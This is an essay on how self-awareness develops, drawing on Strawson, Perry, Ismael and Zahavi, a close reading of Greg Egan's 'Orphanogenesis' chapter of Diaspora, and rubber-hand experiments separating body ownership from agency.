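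Researchers disagree about how early this begins. In his later work, Tomasello held that children become "second persons", whom others address and answer as partners, only at about three, when they come to see themselves as members of a group. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, argue that even infants take a second-personal stance towards others. On Moore and Barresi's account, infants also deal with a "you" in their first months, well before they can think of the "you" and themselves as the same kind of thing. Addressing someone is different from seeing oneself as the same kind of thing as her, so Moll and colleagues may be right about infants even if infants are not reflectively self-aware.

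### Strawson's argument

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson claimed that the link between oneself and others is a matter of logic as well as of psychology. In the third chapter of *Individuals* (1959), he argued roughly as follows:

1. A woman can describe herself as being in pain only if she could describe other people that way too.
2. To do that, she has to be able to pick other people out.
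3. She couldn't pick them out if they were nothing but minds, with no bodies to find them by.

Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, treats this argument as one of the most central in the chapter. It argues against the view, usually credited to Descartes, that what has experiences is a pure mind that merely accompanies a body. Strawson concluded that we start from the idea of a person, a single thing that can both weigh eleven stone and feel depressed, rather than building that idea by adding a mind to a body.

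Strawson's example of depression comes close to Barresi and Moore's theory. A depressed man feels his depression but doesn't observe it, while his friends observe it but don't feel it. Strawson insisted that they are all talking about the same thing. Someone who understood only the feeling, or only the slumped shoulders, would not have the concept of depression.

The first step of Strawson's argument is about what it takes to describe oneself. "In pain" describes one thing as opposed to others only if it makes sense to say it of the others, even if it is false of all of them. This doesn't deny that a man can know he has toothache without thinking about anyone else. Nor does the argument apply to an infant with a sore foot, who can hurt without describing anything.

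Critics accuse Strawson of inferring what a statement means from how we verify it. He held that people's behavior gives us logically adequate grounds for saying what they feel. But one can understand a statement without being able to check it. I know what it would be for a creature in another galaxy to be in pain now, though I could never pick it out or examine it. Perhaps a woman who thinks of herself as in pain needs only the general idea that someone else might be in pain, not the ability to say who is.

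This objection seems right and weakens the second step, but part of the argument is still useful. Anyone who thinks "I am in pain" is using a concept that could apply to others. Reflective self-awareness therefore involves a general idea of things that have experiences, with oneself as one instance. The argument doesn't show that a child must learn to apply the idea to others first.

### What one model saves

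A learner also has a practical reason to treat itself and others as the same kind of thing. Suppose a toddler keeps track of itself, its mother and a visitor, and needs 20 rules (an invented number) to predict each of them. One rule might be "someone who wants a thing looks where she last saw it". If the toddler models each one separately, it needs 60 rules.

Alternatively, it could use one set of 20 rules for all agents and keep four settings for each, recording where the agent is, what it wants, what it last saw and how far it can reach. For three agents, that takes 20 + (3 × 4) = 32 items. In general, n agents take 20n items with separate models and 20 + 4n with a shared one.

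| Number of agents, including oneself | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 40 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | 32 |
| 10 | 200 | 60 |

A learner that never dealt with anyone else would do slightly better without the shared model. The saving starts with the second agent and grows with each new one. The shared model also helps the toddler learn faster. If each rule takes ten examples to learn, three separate models need 600 examples, while the shared model needs 200 for its rules, from any of the agents.

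An agent can use the same rules for itself and others and still be unable to apply what it learns about them to itself. Raileanu's program, which infers other agents' goals from what it would have done in their place, uses one policy for every agent but doesn't include itself among the agents it models. The toddler's model includes the toddler, so the toddler can apply what it learns about others to itself, and what it learns about itself to others.

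The toddler can then use what it learns about others to work out things about itself that it could hardly learn from its own experience alone. It has seen that anyone who stands in the open can be seen, so it can conclude that it can be seen too, even from behind. It has watched the visitor look in the cot for a rattle that was in the drawer, so it can conclude that it too might be wrong about where something is. It couldn't notice such a mistake from its own experience at the time, because a false belief feels just like a true one to the person who has it.

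The toddler's own experience helps it understand others, because it knows what it is like to strain for something and fail to get it. An infant that relies on efficiency alone can predict that the visitor's hand will go around a toy to the blanket. The toddler can also suppose that the visitor has a reason for reaching, feels motivated by it, and will be disappointed if she fails.

Like simulation, the transfer can also go wrong if the toddler fills in the visitor's settings from its own instead of tracking what she last saw.

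### What the shared model leaves out

A shared model could describe every agent in the room, the toddler included, and the toddler might still not know which one it was. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the American philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Perry finally realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

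Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Even if he had learned that the shopper had a beard, taught philosophy and was called John Perry, he would have kept walking unless he also thought "that's me". Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, which means that their reference depends on who says them, where or when. Perry called "I" an essential indexical because no name or description can replace it in the explanation of why he stopped.

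The philosopher David Lewis made the same point that year with two imaginary gods. They know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis argued that each might still not know which god he is. So adding detail to the toddler's model won't help. The model may predict that a toy is about to fall on the child in the cot, but the toddler will duck only if it takes that child to be itself.

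In *Saving the Baby*, Ismael (2006) describes a ship that steers by a map showing the surrounding waters from no particular point of view. The crew take readings, use them to work out the ship's coordinates, and plot its position on the map. Someone in the main cabin, or a computer, compares this position with the destination and chooses a course. The crew carry out the order, and the cycle begins again. Without the plotted position, the crew could not work out which way to turn, even with a perfect map.

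Ismael uses the ship to argue, against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that representing oneself helps control what one does. Dennett compares the self to a termite colony's apparent leader, a convenient fiction that controls nothing. Ismael agrees that nobody sits inside the head watching everything. But a ship that steers by its own position can use everything on the map and change course when its situation changes, whereas a system with separate reflexes responds only to whatever triggers them.

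The toddler can use what it learned earlier to identify which agent in its model is itself. One of the agents has an arm that moves when the toddler issues a command, and a cheek that the toddler feels when something touches it. Reflective self-awareness therefore depends on control and the felt body, because the toddler could not identify itself from knowledge about people alone, however much it had.

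But "the one whose arm I move" still contains an "I", and "the one whose arm moves on command" is only another description. Perry later suggested that an idea of someone becomes an idea of oneself through how one uses it. A person adds to her idea of herself whatever she learns by feeling and looking from where she is, and that idea directly guides what she does. On this view the toddler needs to connect the entry for the child in the cot to its own senses and movements, so that a warning about the child makes it duck, but it doesn't need to discover a further fact about that child. Yatima, the newborn mind in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, makes this connection last.

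*Human Persons as Social Entities* distinguishes a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants have, from a robust one, which requires a concept of oneself that doesn't rely on any description. This agrees with Perry, but the paper adds that people acquire such a concept only along with a language. The ship example suggests that a system can mark its own position, and steer by that mark, without words. Even if the mark doesn't count as a concept, it serves much of the same purpose, and a child might have something like it before being able to say "I".

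### Already self-aware?

The philosopher Dan Zahavi would say that all of this places self-awareness too late, because experience involves it from the start. When an infant's foot hurts, the infant feels the pain as its own before it has any concept of pain or of itself. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, follows Zahavi in calling this pre-reflective self-awareness and lists five features of it. There is something it is like to have the experience. The experience comes before reflection and makes reflection possible. It doesn't present the self as an object to look at. It is given as mine and not yours, and it unfolds over time.

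One argument for this view is that reflection couldn't create self-awareness in someone who had none. If a pain became mine only when I recognised it as mine, I would have to match it to something I already knew to be me, which raises the question of how I knew that. To avoid an endless regress, I must have some awareness of myself that doesn't depend on recognising anything. Perry's story supports the same conclusion, since no description of the shopper could tell him that he was the shopper.

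Not everyone accepts that experience is always given as someone's own. Rousse notes that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger speculates that there could be experience with the first three of these features in which nothing is given as mine. Scholars also disagree about whether William James held the view. Some psychologists equate pre-reflective self-awareness with his "I", the self as knower, but Marraffa and Paternoster argue in *A Third Person Approach to Self-Consciousness* that this misunderstands him.

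Much of Zahavi's disagreement with Barresi and Moore disappears once they specify which kind of self-awareness they mean. Zahavi doesn't claim that a newborn thinks of itself as one person among others, and Barresi and Moore don't deny that it feels pain. They also allow that the self is implicit in first-person information. Brinck, in *An outline of a theory of person-consciousness*, distinguishes indexical, detached and social self-awareness, and Rakoczy (2009), in *Kinds of selves*, suggests that each form of intentionality brings its own form of selfhood. For Rousse, reflective self-consciousness includes making up one's own mind and answering to others for what one believes, which is a higher standard than Barresi and Moore set.

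Part of the disagreement remains even once the terms are clear. A robot that listed itself among the agents in its model, knew which one it was and acted accordingly, but felt nothing, would have the structure that Barresi and Moore describe, plus Perry's link to action. Zahavi would say that it lacks any self-awareness, because it experiences nothing as its own. Observing how the robot models agents could not settle whether he is right. But even if he is right about experience, his view doesn't explain how a child comes to think of itself as one of many, and that still needs explaining.

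Meltzoff objects for a different reason. In his "like me" account, infants start out seeing themselves and others as the same kind of thing, because from birth they match the acts they see with the acts they feel. This dispute is also partly about what words mean. A newborn that matched its tongue movements to an adult's would have found a likeness between two movements, but it wouldn't yet have classed itself and the adult as things that look, want and can be mistaken, which is what Barresi and Moore mean by understanding oneself and others in the same terms.

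Meltzoff disagrees with Moore and Barresi about what an infant needs before it can apply its own experience to someone else. For Meltzoff, the match between its own acts and other people's is enough, so a new experience should carry over to others almost at once. For Moore and Barresi, the infant must first have shared its attention to objects with someone. The blindfold experiments fit both views, because one-year-olds have usually done this already. The sticky-mittens experiment would favour Meltzoff, since three-month-olds have not yet shared attention in this way, but direct perception explains its results equally well. A better test would give the blindfold to infants of about eight months, only some of whom already share attention to toys. If only those infants then treated a blindfolded adult as unable to see, the result would support Moore and Barresi.

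## How Greg Egan's orphan becomes self-aware

A mind could keep track of one person, know what that person believed and even call that person "I", yet not realise that it was that person. *Orphanogenesis*, the first chapter of the novel *Diaspora* (Egan, 1997), describes a mind that reaches this point and then realises that it is that person. Greg Egan, an Australian science fiction writer who studied mathematics and worked as a programmer, explains the mind's growth one mechanism at a time. The chapter is a long thought experiment in which a single learner goes through versions of many steps that psychologists and engineers have proposed separately.

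SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* groups *Diaspora* as the last of four novels in a loose sequence called Subjective Cosmology. Egan told Farr (1997), in *Piffle interview*, that it begins about a thousand years in the future, when most of human civilisation has moved inside computers. In his earlier novel *Permutation City*, people find it traumatic to become software. He told Marisa O'Keeffe in 1998 that in *Diaspora* he wanted to show such a world from the view of an insider who finds it normal.

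The insider is an orphan that grows in Konishi polis, a society of conscious software whose hardware lies under the Siberian tundra. A program called the conceptory, which isn't conscious, usually grows new citizens for parents who want them. Now and then it grows one without parents, to learn what untried variations do. The plan for a mind is a string of a billion short instructions. For an orphan, the conceptory picks a thousand places where it has only ever tried one instruction and fills them at random. It then grows the mind in rounds and checks it after each one, ready to end the process if something goes wrong. (Egan calls citizens "ve" instead of "he" or "she", and calls the orphan "it" until it becomes a citizen.)

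### Words and pictures first

By the two-hundredth round the orphan has one channel for images and another for words, but it can't yet make sense of either. It sends out requests for data, most of which fail, until a built-in bias leads it to the polis library. The library returns a picture of a lion and the word for it. The orphan requests the same picture again and again until the picture no longer registers as a change, and then tries something else.

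The orphan now has two competing drives, one for novelty and one for recurring patterns, and it repeats whatever gives it a good balance of both. As in learning-progress play, it avoids both monotony and chaos, but it doesn't measure whether its predictions are improving.

The orphan builds ten thousand small recognisers from the library's pictures, each of which responds to one word or one kind of image. Recognisers that often fire together become linked, so the sight of a lion primes the one for the word "lion" before the word arrives, and the orphan begins to expect things. Later it forms symbols, which can trigger each other even when no lion is in view.

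At about the two-thousandth round, the symbols start competing to produce words and images of their own. Nobody else receives these, but the output channels connect to the input channels inside the orphan, so it hears and sees what it produces. The words "Lion chasing antelope" win, though the scene also contains birds, grass and dust. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, points out that this inner speech helps the orphan attend to what matters.

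The orphan now has a large vocabulary, a short-term memory and a simple stream of consciousness, but it doesn't know that it exists. It already has some control, since it chooses what to look at and hears every word it produces. But almost everything it sees depends on its own requests, so nothing stands out as the part it controls. An infant that could only move its eyes would be in much the same position.

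The philosopher Dan Zahavi might say that the orphan is already self-aware if it experiences anything at all. Egan later describes it as bored and as startled, but he uses similar words for mere components of its mind, calling one startled and giving another a "scream of boredom". So we can't tell from his wording whether the orphan feels anything at this stage.

### Looking for an answer

Soon after the five-thousandth round, the part of the orphan that addresses its output to others becomes active. This part is designed to seek out anything that responds and to pull the orphan's attention there. The library never responds, so this part weakens the orphan's interest in it and moves its attention from one source to another. The orphan glimpses a dust storm on Mars. It finds live pictures from a drone approaching some lions, but the scene seems frozen, and the orphan moves on.

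The orphan eventually reaches a forum, a virtual square where citizens appear as human-shaped figures called icons. It calls out "People!" and one of them turns and says, "Hello, orphan." The orphan's restlessness fades at once. Like the simulated agents that earned rewards for two-way exchanges, it stays near others because they answer, without needing to understand what they are.

The orphan also copies every icon it meets, because each recogniser also serves as a template for producing what it recognises. Egan has given it the common form for seeing and doing that Andrew Meltzoff attributes to newborns, so it never faces the correspondence problem. But the orphan doesn't learn from copying that it resembles anyone, because it has only a faint mental image of its own icon and has never seen that icon among the others.

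### The fourth citizen

Three citizens, Inoshiro (who has pewter-coloured skin), Gabriel (who has golden fur) and Blanca (a black silhouette), begin a naming game with the orphan. One points at another and asks "Ve is—?", and somebody supplies the name. The orphan joins in easily, and then Gabriel points at the orphan.

The orphan turns its viewpoint around to see what is behind it and finds nothing. It backs away towards Gabriel, and for the first time its viewpoint and its icon are in different places. It sees a fourth citizen in front of it, a clumsy mixture of black fur and yellow metal.

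The orphan avoids the problem of the twins in the cot, where a frown teaches an infant about itself only if the infant knows the frown is meant for it. The orphan follows Gabriel's finger to a place and finds something there, without having to know that the thing is itself. Other people matter because they draw its attention to something it had never looked at.

The orphan next learns from what it can control. The fourth citizen changes colour and shape exactly as the orphan fidgets. The orphan pictures Inoshiro's icon wriggling in the same way and tries to make it happen, but only the fourth citizen wriggles. In terms of agency gain, the orphan's intentions greatly improve its predictions of the fourth citizen but don't improve its predictions of Inoshiro at all. The fourth citizen also stays close to the orphan's viewpoint, and disappears whenever the viewpoint drifts back to where the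 fourth citizen's icon stands. Because the orphan has no limbs to feel, this closeness is the nearest thing it has to a felt body.

Despite all this, the orphan does not yet know that it is looking at itself. It has found the one citizen it can control but still regards that citizen as just another one, much as John Perry kept looking for the shopper with the torn sack before he realized that he was that shopper.

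Matthews traces the orphan's first stirrings of consciousness to its separation from the conceptory. He thinks the library's indifference and the joining of input and output at one address help cause that separation. The indifference does drive the orphan out to meet people. But the orphan first sees itself when input and output are at separate addresses again, and the conceptory releases it only once it is already self-aware.

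### A copied mind

Inoshiro gets bored and mocks the orphan by switching icons and shouting that ve is an orphan who doesn't even know how ve looks. This nearly breaks the orphan's way of telling citizens apart, because Inoshiro now behaves like the fourth citizen but doesn't follow the orphan's intentions.

By this time the orphan's symbol for the fourth citizen includes an appearance and a location. It also includes a summary of the orphan's own goals and mental images, because these predict what the fourth citizen will do. The symbol thus combines information from the inside and the outside, as in John Barresi and Chris Moore's intentional schema. The infant in their example combines the two by looking at a cat with its mother, whereas the orphan does so by looking at itself.

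Symbols in this mind readily borrow parts from each other, and the symbol for Inoshiro copies the summary of a mind. Egan then takes it through these stages:

1. The copy is still connected to the orphan's own goals, so it predicts that Inoshiro will do whatever the orphan is planning.
2. Inoshiro never does, and the connections weaken with each failure.
3. What remains is an empty model of a mind, with room for goals and images but no contents.
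4. The symbol tries out different contents until it finds some that fit Inoshiro's behaviour.
5. The orphan grasps that Inoshiro was imitating the fourth citizen.

Simulation theory requires people to set aside their own wants and knowledge when they model someone else, but it doesn't explain how a beginner learns to do that. In Egan's version, the beginner starts out wholly egocentric, and its errors separate its model of the other from its own wants and knowledge, without any need for insight. On Victoria Southgate's hypothesis, infants would not start out egocentric, because they would at first favour what others attend to.

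The orphan takes its name from a library scene in which a human lifts up a lion cub whose mother lies dead and calls it "Poor little Yatima". After the orphan repeats the phrase in the forum, everyone calls the fourth citizen Yatima. The orphan soon learns to say "I" and "me" instead, but Egan writes that this was "just grammar, not self-awareness". A child can likewise learn the rule for using a word without having the thought it expresses. Philippe Rochat's three-year-old named the girl on the television but still asked why that girl was wearing her shirt. Matthews quotes a similar passage from a story by Hiroshi Yamamoto, in which a robot called Ibis can't say when she first realised that "I" was more than a pronoun.

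### The asteroid

Blanca takes the orphan to watch a crowd of citizens gathered in a virtual view of space. Far away, robots are about to use a laser to deflect an asteroid that might otherwise hit the Earth in three hundred thousand years. Inoshiro explains this, but the orphan doesn't understand. It sees a rock moving at a constant speed in a straight line and a lot of people staring at it.

The orphan now has a general symbol for people, which includes their having beliefs, and it wonders what these people believe. Blanca has just been playing a game by jumping unpredictably around the forum, so the orphan thinks they may expect the rock to jump too. It is sure they are wrong, because the rock isn't a citizen and won't play games. It can't put this into words, so it flies ahead of the rock towards the crowd to show them the rock's path.

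The orphan has distinguished an agent from an object, attributed a false belief to the crowd and tried to correct it. To explain why Yatima is flying ahead of a rock, the orphan's symbol for Yatima must now include beliefs about what other people believe. Its symbols for everyone else copy this feature.

By the time it reaches the crowd, the orphan has begun to suspect that nobody needed a demonstration. Then the laser fires, and the rock's course shifts very slightly. The orphan wonders whether everyone had been waiting to see this. Yatima was wrong about what the crowd thought, and perhaps the crowd now knows it.

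### From a copy to a link

Inoshiro is furious with the orphan for showing off. Gabriel asks the orphan why Inoshiro thinks Yatima flew with the asteroid, and it answers, "I don't know what Inoshiro thinks."

Gabriel's question is close to the central one in Alan Dix's history of the self, where a man with a spear works out what a woman thinks he intends. The man finds a model of himself in her mind, but the orphan can't find a model of itself in Inoshiro's. This failure makes the orphan notice that it does know one citizen's thoughts for certain.

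By now the orphan's mind is full of duplicate models. In a simplified version with only the four friends, it has a model of each citizen, and each of these contains models of what that citizen believes about all four. That makes 4 + (4 × 4) = 20 models. The orphan has to store Inoshiro's beliefs about Blanca separately because they may differ from its own. But Yatima's beliefs are the orphan's own, so the four models inside the symbol for Yatima duplicate models the orphan already has. It can replace them with links to those models, which leaves 16.

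Three of these links are simple. The fourth is strange, because the model of what Yatima thinks about Yatima now points back to the mind that contains it. For a moment the orphan thinks that Yatima thinks that it thinks, and so on in a circle. Then it cuts the last unnecessary links, leaving "I am thinking". Similarly, a complete map of a town, pinned up in the town square, would have to include a picture of itself, and another inside that, without end. A map that marks its own position with an arrow avoids this, and Jenann Ismael's ship uses such a mark to steer.

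This step adds a test based on beliefs to the earlier accounts. A toddler with a shared model of everyone in the room can find itself in the model by asking whose arm it moves or whose cheek it feels. The orphan instead asks whose beliefs always match what it takes to be true. A friend who agreed with the orphan about everything would pass this test only until the orphan changed its mind, because the friend's beliefs wouldn't change at the same moment.

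The merger can't be complete, though. Yatima's present beliefs match the orphan's, but Yatima's earlier belief about the crowd doesn't, because the orphan has just discovered that it was false. A mind that kept only links to its current beliefs would lose the record of its mistakes, much like the young children in Alison Gopnik's argument, who misreport what they used to believe. A working version would have to store past beliefs separately.

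Peter Carruthers would also question the orphan's certainty. In the story, the orphan knows itself directly because Egan connects its self-model to the thing it models. Carruthers says humans lack this kind of access.

The chapter ends with Yatima asking who is seeing the stars and thinking these thoughts, and answering "I am." One symbol among thousands holds the others together, in Egan's phrase, "like skin". In 2009 Egan complained to Russell Blackford about people who call the self an illusion. He thinks the self exists as much as anything else does, even though people hold many mistaken ideas about it. Yatima's self fits this view, since it is an ordinary part of the mind with a function.

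### A claim that others can check

The chapter also deals with what belongs to the orphan. Every citizen's icon gives off a tag that identifies the citizen. When the orphan first copies Inoshiro, it copies the tag as well. Inoshiro angrily tells it, "No one will believe you if you claim to be me." Ve sends a second tag as a challenge, and the orphan can't respond.

An identity in Konishi is therefore a possession, in the sense that it is someone's own because others respect the claim. The orphan can display Inoshiro's tag perfectly but can't make it its own. At the end Yatima gets a signature, which consists of two enormous numbers, one public and one private. Blanca checks it as follows:

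1. Yatima's icon sends out a tag that claims to be Yatima's.
2. Blanca sends a random number, encoded with the public half of Yatima's signature so that only the private half can decode it.
3. A small part of Yatima's mind decodes the number, encodes it again with Blanca's public signature and sends it back.
4. Blanca decodes the reply and can see whether it is the same number.

An impostor could copy the tag and even record the whole exchange, but the next challenge would use a different number.

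The conceptory supplies the signature only once the orphan's mind meets every criterion in the polis's definition of self-awareness, so for a moment Yatima knows who ve is but couldn't prove it to anyone. A mind could also prove its identity without knowing itself, since Yatima's reply to Blanca's challenge goes out automatically, before ve has time to wonder what the challenge means. Knowing oneself is therefore different from having a recognised claim to an identity, which comes from the polis.

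Until the orphan becomes self-aware, the conceptory can alter or end the orphan's mind. Afterwards, the conceptory gives the orphan, now named Yatima, the machinery that runs its mind, and only Yatima can reprogram that machinery.

### Where the orphan differs from an infant

The orphan has no body, and it knows ten thousand words before it has met anybody. A human infant begins with touch, movement and the feel of its own limbs, and takes about a year to say its first word. If infants first become aware of themselves through the agreement of sight and touch, neither they nor the orphan could become self-aware the way the other does.

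Unlike an infant, the orphan also sees itself the same way it sees everyone else, which removes much of the difficulty that Barresi and Moore set out to explain. It doesn't have to learn to move, because its icon changes as soon as it pictures the change.

The orphan's designers built in its bias towards the library, its need for a response, the geometry it uses to follow a pointing finger and the basic grammar of its language. Infants may be born with some of these too, but researchers have to demonstrate each one, which can be hard, as with newborn imitation.

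### What the story can show

The chapter shows that the sequence is coherent. The orphan doesn't need a self to browse a library, crave an answer, copy an icon or notice which icon it can steer, and each step produces something the next can use. Egan's orphan learns a lot while treating itself as a stranger for most of the chapter. This counts against the argument that a learner must know which thing is itself before it can learn anything about itself.

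Egan's story can't show that any mind does develop like this. Ye's small network was much simpler than the orphan, but Ye ran it and could find out where it failed. Egan could write that the orphan's failed predictions weaken exactly the right connections without having to test whether they would. A programmer who tried to build the orphan might find that the same failures destroyed the whole model of Inoshiro, or that the circle of thoughts about thoughts never settled.

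Egan told Blackford that even the most careful science fiction writers make choices that let them tell the story they want. In 1998 he was fairly sure that conscious software would exist within his lifetime, but said he didn't know how it would first arise. Literary Hub's *In Praise of the Info Dump* praises the account of Yatima's birth, but calls it an exaggeration to say that the novel's events could happen. The chapter never lists the criteria in the polis's definition of self-awareness, so readers can't check whether the orphan meets them.

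## Whether what is controlled is what is one's own

Liesner and Kunde (2021), in *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self*, argue that controlling something is not enough to make it feel like part of one's body. They reason that when a woman moves her eyes to the left, the image of the room slides across her retinas, and she controls this slide as reliably as she controls her hand. If the self were whatever an agent controls, the walls and furniture would be part of her.

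A defender of that view might reply that the woman's brain can cancel this slide with a copy of the command to her eyes, much as a turning fly does. For a learner that tracks where things are instead of where their images fall, the furniture's agency gain is zero. The argument therefore works only against a learner that hasn't yet learned to allow for its own eye movements.

Mirrors are a bigger problem for the control account. The woman's reflection moves whenever she does, even after she has allowed for her eye movements, yet she doesn't take it for a second body. Liesner and Kunde explain this by distinguishing public signals from private ones. Anyone in the room can see her hand move or a brush touch it, but only she can feel the movement and the touch. Her body is the only object that gives her these private signals.

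On their account, the sense of agency comes from a match between the effect someone wanted and the effect she got. That effect can be a feeling in her wrist or a light coming on across the room, so agency doesn't depend on private signals. Body ownership does, because something she only sees can come to feel like part of her body only if it coincides with something she feels. For a robot, joint readings or pressure sensors in an artificial skin might serve the same purpose, provided that only its own body can produce those signals.

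### A wooden finger

The original rubber hand illusion used brushstrokes on motionless hands, so it couldn't show what control adds. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012), in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*, built a version in which the false hand moves. Each participant put their right hand into a box with a gloved wooden hand on top. A thin rod joined the participant's hidden index finger to the wooden one, so the two rose and fell together.

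In one experiment, 32 people either tapped the finger themselves or relaxed while the experimenter moved the rod. The wooden hand either pointed the same way as the real one or faced the opposite way. After three minutes, people rated statements such as "I felt as if the rubber hand was my hand" and "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw" from −3 to 3. These were the average ratings:

| Who moved the finger | Position of the wooden hand | Ownership | Agency |
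|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Same way as the real hand | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| The person | Turned round | −0.62 | 2.20 |
| The experimenter | Same way as the real hand | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| The experimenter | Turned round | −0.91 | −1.50 |

People lost the sense of ownership but kept the sense of agency when the hand was turned round, and they lost agency but kept ownership when the experimenter moved the finger. In a separate experiment, a delay of about half a second between the two fingers eliminated both. Another group showed a proprioceptive drift of 1.73 centimetres towards the wooden finger after moving in time with it. People with more drift tended to report more ownership, but not more agency.

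These results count strongly against equating control with body ownership in adults. But someone whose finger the experimenter lifts may recognise the feeling as her own only because she has so often produced it by lifting the finger herself.

*Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* (Abdulkarim, Guterstam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 29 people, using every combination of movement, timing and position, and found the same separation. But people reported more ownership when they moved the finger themselves than when the experimenter moved it, so control seems able to strengthen ownership without being necessary for it. Other evidence on whether control strengthens ownership is mixed. *Instant disembodiment of virtual body parts* lists studies on both sides, and *Body ownership and the four-hand illusion* suggests that the result depends on the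 experiment's design. In *Interplay of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Thorne and colleagues, 2014), reported ownership depended mainly on the false hand's position.

Abdulkarim and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the illusion. Feelings of ownership and agency were associated with activity in largely different regions, although one part of the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, was active for both. An area that handles touch and limb position was more active when people felt both at once. These results fit the idea that ownership and agency are two processes that interact, but some of the effects were statistically significant only when the researchers limited the test to regions they had chosen in advance.

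Oka and Isoda (2026), in *Brain mechanisms underlying self-other distinction for bodily self-recognition*, propose that the brain instead estimates a single probability that what it observes is the self. It combines three cues: how a body looks, whether its movements match what the observer does and feels, and the angle from which the observer sees it. If the cues are independent,

P(self | cues) ∝ P(appearance | self) × P(match | self) × P(angle | self) × P(self).

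Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wooden hand is at first equally likely to be one's own or someone else's. Its shape is twice as likely if it is one's own than if it is someone else's, and its movement in time with one's own is ten times as likely. If the hand faces the wrong way, and that angle is fifty times as likely for someone else's hand, the odds that it is one's own are 2 × 10 ÷ 50, or 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 29%. If it faces the right way, and that angle is three times as likely for one's own hand, the odds are 2 × 10 × 3, or 60 to 1, which is a probability of over 98%.

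The calculation accounts well for ownership and explains why a person's reflection, seen from the wrong angle, doesn't feel like a second body. But a single probability can't be low because the wooden hand isn't hers and also high because she is moving it, so a learner needs at least two estimates to reproduce Kalckert and Ehrsson's results. Oka and Isoda have so far tested their model only on simulated neurons whose hidden state they set themselves.

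### Disowned limbs and disobedient ones

After a stroke, usually in the right half of the brain, some people deny that their left arm is theirs and may say it belongs to a doctor or a relative. Neurologists call this somatoparaphrenia. The arm is usually paralysed, and on the control account the person disowns it because she can't move it. But loss of control can't be the whole explanation, because most people with a paralysed arm still call it their own.

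Private signals don't explain it completely either. In 2002 Gabriella Bottini and colleagues described a woman who believed that her left hand was her niece's. She didn't feel a touch on it when the examiner said he was going to touch her left hand, but she did when he said he was going to touch her niece's hand. Liesner and Kunde hold that private signals infallibly show that one's own body is present, and that a person can misjudge where a limb is but not whose it is. Yet this woman felt touches on a hand that she attributed to someone else. Her brain damage may have prevented her from using the signals normally, but her case still shows that feeling a touch on a hand and registering that hand as one's own are separate steps.

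The opposite disorder is the anarchic hand, in which a hand makes purposeful movements that its owner doesn't want. Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described a woman whose left hand, to her dismay, picked up leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth. People with an anarchic hand know that the hand is theirs but complain that they can't control it, so they have body ownership without agency in a limb that is fully able to move. Doctors often use the broader name "alien hand", which also covers people to whom the hand feels foreign.

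Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force is moving them. They recognize the moving body as their own but are wrong about who controls it. People can also make the opposite error and feel that they control a movement someone else is making. According to Kalckert's thesis, *Moving a rubber hand*, people prone to delusions tend to give higher agency ratings when the experimenter moves the hand for them.

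A few people have lost touch and proprioception through nerve damage but can still move and watch their limbs. They have control with hardly any private signals, so they are the most direct clinical test of Liesner and Kunde's view. Some report that their body no longer has clear boundaries, or that they experience it as a tool for affecting the world. Others describe a disembodied, floating feeling after the damage. Liesner and Kunde think such people may learn to rely on the unique way their arms look from their own viewpoint, though this takes time and effort. Control and sight therefore seem able to replace some of what touch and proprioception normally provide, but only poorly.

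### Tools

A tool is under its user's control but has no feeling. Liesner and Kunde give the example of a stick for cooking sausages over a campfire. The cook may use it so skilfully that it seems like part of her arm, but she uses it because it can't feel the heat. She also has good reason to keep watching her hand, which can bleed, unlike the stick.

Reliable control over something, such as a tool, doesn't seem to be enough to make it feel like part of the body. In one study that Liesner and Kunde describe, people moved a cursor on a screen with a hand they couldn't see. The cursor sometimes moved in the same direction as the hand and sometimes in exactly the opposite direction. People could predict the cursor perfectly in both cases, so its agency gain should have been equally high. But they showed signs of ownership only when it moved in the same direction as the hand.

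Liesner and Kunde suggest that people suppress the feeling of their hand when it conflicts with what they see, because the conflict interferes with planning. This would leave no felt movement for the seen one to match. This part of their explanation is still a conjecture. They also report that the sense of agency weakens when seen and felt movements disagree, even if control remains equally good, so agency ratings don't measure control alone.

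A prosthetic limb is more like a body part than a stick is. Liesner and Kunde cite evidence that practice in controlling a prosthesis, with sensory feedback, makes it feel more like the wearer's own and weakens the phantom limb, the lingering feeling of the missing limb. They suggest that the prosthesis may come to feel like part of the body partly because the wearer transfers remembered feelings from the lost limb to it.

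An agent can also benefit from tracking how well it controls something without sensing that the thing is part of itself. In *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021) built a simulated agent that estimates how much control it has from how well its predictions come true, and uses the estimate to adjust its actions. Their model doesn't assume a sense of body ownership. A carpenter using a borrowed hammer likewise has to know how well she controls it, but the hammer still belongs to someone else, even if it comes to feel like part of her arm.

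### Holding and owning

Control is neither necessary nor sufficient for ownership. A carpenter may be using a borrowed hammer while her own is locked in a shed across town. Private signals don't help her tell which hammer is hers, because she can't feel anything in either one. Similarly, the orphan in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* couldn't make another citizen's identity tag its own just by displaying it.

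Some psychologists have tried to derive possession from control. David McClelland suggested in 1951 that outside objects become part of the self when we can control them as we control an arm or a leg. Russell Belk took up the idea in his 1988 account of possessions as an "extended self". It may explain why people grow attached to things they use often, but control isn't enough for ownership, since a thief who drives off in someone's car controls it without owning it.

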